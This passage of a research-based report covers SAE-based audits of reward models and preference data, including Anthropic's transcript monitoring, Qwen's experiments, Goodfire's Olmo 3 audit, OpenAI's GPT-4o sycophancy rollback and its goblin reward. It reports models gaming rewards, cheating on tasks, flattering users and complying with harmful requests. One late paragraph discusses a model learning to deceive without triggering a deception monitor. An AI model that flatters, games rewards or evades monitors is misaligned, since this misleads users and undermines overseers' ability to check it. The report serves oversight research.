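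The researchers also trained an ordinary SAE and matched each trait to the most closely related feature. The average correlation between trait and feature was 0.26, against 0.55 for their supervised units. Editing along the SAE's decoder directions raised accuracy by only about half a point on each test, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points for the $\mathbf{C}_a$ directions. A feature can thus be good for recognising a trait even if its decoder direction works poorly for removing that trait from the score. This result comes from a model's final activations and may not hold in the early layers where SteerRM works.

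### Training language models on the edited scores

Of these five projects, only BiasReducer trained language models against an edited reward model and compared them with models trained against the original. The researchers used the reward model RM-Mistral-7B to train two small language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the models' answers for quality on a scale of 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

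| Language model | Training reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting model) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting model) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
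| | Edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training against the original reward model made Qwen's answers 21% longer but hardly better. With the edited reward, they grew by only 4% and their quality rose more. Llama's answers improved equally under both rewards, but became shorter and less sycophantic with the edited one. The edits had a similar effect on verbosity when the reward model picked the best of 16, 64 or 256 candidate answers without any training.

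This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because the language models could exploit whatever bias remained. But the experiment was small. It used RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that had gained the most from the edits in two of the three tests, so other reward models might improve less. Sycophancy was low from the start and changed by only a few hundredths. A single model judge, Claude, rated everything, and people might disagree with it about which words were unnecessary.

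## Use in developers' training

No company seems to have said that an SAE audit of its preference data or reward model changed how it trained a model it released. Several companies have done related work. Anthropic has run SAEs on its models and on transcripts from their training, Alibaba's Qwen team has used SAE features in training experiments, and Goodfire has audited the preference data behind the open Olmo 3 models. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two unwanted habits that its models picked up in training, and it doesn't mention SAEs in either.

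### Examining models and their training transcripts

Anthropic reports its use of interpretability tools in system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card in 2025 was the first for which Anthropic used tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed SAE features among several such tools it was trying out in its alignment assessment. Researchers do this work after the company has chosen the model's training data, so a finding is more likely to help the next model than the current one.

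The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, comes closer to an audit of training. It describes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, part of an unofficial online summary of the card, Anthropic first identified SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend). An automated pipeline then periodically sampled transcripts and used the features to flag them. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, adds that Anthropic trained the SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through a snapshot of the model.

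These transcripts are records of the model's own work during training, not preference pairs. The researchers also chose the concepts before looking for matching features, so the monitoring is more like a targeted test for known problems than a search for unknown ones.

*Reward Hacking*, another page of the summary, reports that cheating on tasks increased more during post-training than any other category of misbehaviour, and that Anthropic traced at least some of these effects to specific data that reinforced related behaviour. The summary doesn't make clear whether Anthropic found that data through SAE features or whether it then changed the data.

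Anthropic reports a clearer case of an interpretability tool exposing bad training data, but the tool was not an SAE. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic says that natural language autoencoders, which it trains to describe a model's activations in sentences, helped its researchers find the data that caused this. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The researchers then found training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses had not. Anthropic presumably corrected these examples. The fault was a processing error unrelated to raters' preferences.

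### Alibaba's training experiments

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for seven of its models and used SAE features to change how models train. One experiment addressed models that slip into Chinese while answering in English. The team ranked the features active in one such answer, found a prominent feature for Chinese, and suppressed it, which kept the answer in English. For a more lasting fix, the team added a term to the training loss that penalises activity in language-specific features while the model learns from example answers.

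A second experiment dealt with answers that repeat themselves endlessly, which occur too rarely for reinforcement learning to penalize them often. The team amplified features related to repetition to make the model produce such answers, which gave the training clear examples of what to avoid. The team also used SAE features to generate safety examples. Alibaba Cloud describes the general idea as using information about inactive features to construct targeted data.

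Here a developer changed its data and training objectives based on SAE features. But the Qwen team already knew about both faults and did not find them by auditing preference pairs or a reward model. Alibaba Cloud promotes the features as a training aid that effectively reduces such faults, but this describes the tool's capabilities, not a particular released model. In its conclusion, the Qwen team leaves use in training pipelines to future work, so the company probably did not train its released models this way.

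### An outside audit of Olmo 3's data

The audit of Dolci by Bhalla and colleagues is the best-documented SAE audit of preference data that a developer used for a released model. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, made Dolci and used it to train Olmo 3. The researchers work at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, and one of the main authors, Leon Bergen, is also an associate professor at UC San Diego.

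Ai2 (2026) published an approving account of the audit in September. Ai2 accepts that preference training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests and that Goodfire traced part of this to particular pairs in Dolci. It also highlights the questionable fan fiction, in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish nearby. In these pairs, the preferred response contained the scene and the rejected one was a refusal. Ai2 notes that researchers knew to test for compliance with harmful requests, but nobody had thought to test for this kind of fan fiction.

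Ai2 reports no change to Dolci or to Olmo's training as a result. Goodfire itself ran the experiments with repaired data. Ai2 had changed its training for a different reason when it made Olmo 3.1. VentureBeat reported that Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, with more passes over the same data.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* says the company is building the techniques into Silico, its platform for model developers, and invites people who train models to sign up. It names no developer that has used the techniques on a released model.

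WIMHF doesn't show adoption by a developer either. One of its authors, Smitha Milli, works at Meta, but Movva and colleagues state that Meta only advised and that all data access and experiments took place at UC Berkeley. They don't mention any resulting changes by LMArena, which collected the unsafe votes, or by a company that trains on them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's best-known correction of a training mistake began when users and staff noticed the model's behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

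The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because it can favour agreeable answers.

Before launch, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the positive results. After two days of monitoring early use, including user feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

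OpenAI therefore suspected the reward signal after reviewing what was new in the update. It calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal to test whether the flattery went away. The company withdrew the whole update, added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It had also promised to refine its core training techniques in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It didn't say whether it would keep using the thumbs signal.

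A targeted test could probably have caught this. Sharma and colleagues had documented sycophancy in 2023, and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. An SAE audit of the feedback might have shown a preference for agreement before training. WIMHF would have needed changes for this, because it ignores the prompt and compares two responses, while a thumbs-up applies to one. Auditing the thumbs data alone also could not have shown how much the new signal would weaken the primary one.

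General tests for sycophancy can miss narrow faults that an open-ended audit is better suited to find. Goodfire's researchers expected training on Dolci to make their model more sycophantic, but their evaluations showed almost no overall change. Sycophancy increased only when users asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, which the trained model praised.

### A reward for goblins

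OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later case in which the company traced a reward signal much more precisely. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. A safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in their check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

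The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often per response with it as without it.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Mentions of creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's outputs as training examples can reinforce such a habit.

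OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. It had also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

This is the clearest public example of a developer finding a faulty reward and changing both the reward and the data. Once someone had noticed the word, a targeted test that counted it and compared scores was enough, but reaching that point took months and several releases. An audit that lists unexpected traits could in principle have flagged the creatures before anyone complained.

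Goodfire cites its planted goblins as evidence for this, saying its pipeline identified and removed the habit. The experiment in the paper by Bhalla and colleagues is weaker support than that suggests, because the researchers already knew the trait and built a detector for it from separate examples. This tests the repair well, but it doesn't show that an auditor who didn't know about the goblins would have found them. OpenAI's creatures may also have been much rarer in its training data, which would make them harder for an SAE to pick up.

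### Why adoption could be invisible

Goodfire could audit Olmo 3 because Ai2 publishes the preference pairs, intermediate versions of the model, the training recipes and the evaluations. Bergen said this meant the researchers "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. When companies keep their preference data private, outsiders can't compare one version of the data with the next.

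Companies also have little reason to describe problems they caught early. OpenAI explained the thumbs signal after a failure that many users had seen. If an audit had led the company to drop the signal before launch, there would have been no rollback to explain and possibly no public account. OpenAI also says the goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, but does not describe them. Developers may therefore be using SAEs privately for this purpose, but the secrecy is not evidence that they are.

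### Why developers may not be using the audits

The best-documented reason for developers not to use SAEs in training is doubt about the method, which led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to deprioritise SAE research. The Qwen team, which is enthusiastic about SAEs, wrote in 2026 that researchers still mostly use SAE features to analyse models after training, and that the connection to model development "remains underexplored".

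The descriptions of ready-made features can also be poor. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) examined 200 randomly chosen features from one of Google's SAEs, which has about 262,000. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no clear pattern. The published description was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate description. These results cover one SAE on one layer, and judging coherence is partly subjective. WIMHF's small SAEs did much better, though on WIMHF's own, more lenient test. A developer who had tried only the large SAEs might reasonably distrust the whole approach.

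Goodfire also documents the limits of the repairs, which make an audit less useful because developers can't fix everything it finds. The company says developing better methods for context-specific problems, such as the flattery about physics, is one of its most urgent tasks.

None of these companies has explained why it doesn't use SAE audits, so the other likely reasons are inferences. Simpler checks may be enough for most purposes. OpenAI needed only word counts and score comparisons to find the goblin reward, and a commenter on Riggs and Brinkmann's post said that people at AI companies already look for biases by reading high-scoring responses.

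Compute probably matters less for WIMHF, which needs only one very small network per dataset and short judgments from a language model. It could matter more for audits based on a model's activations. Goodfire trained new SAEs on its fine-tuned Llama model before it could audit Dolci, and a developer might have to repeat that step for each new model.

Preference data may also be a shrinking share of the reward signals developers train on. OpenAI uses reward signals "from a variety of sources", including some for correctness and safety, so an audit of preference pairs would cover only some of what shapes the model.

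Developers may also want to keep interpretability tools separate from training. If a company penalises a model whenever an SAE feature for deception is active, the model may learn to deceive in ways that don't activate the feature, which would make the SAE less useful for detecting deception. This objection applies to penalties on activations, like the one the Qwen team used against code-switching. It applies much less to WIMHF, which analyses text with a separate embedding model, so the trained model has no activation penalty to evade.

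The methods are new. Movva and colleagues presented WIMHF at a 2026 conference, and Goodfire's paper appeared in June 2026. A developer that adopted these audits in the summer of 2026 might not yet have released a model that benefited from them, because even a known fix can come too late for a model already in training, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.5.
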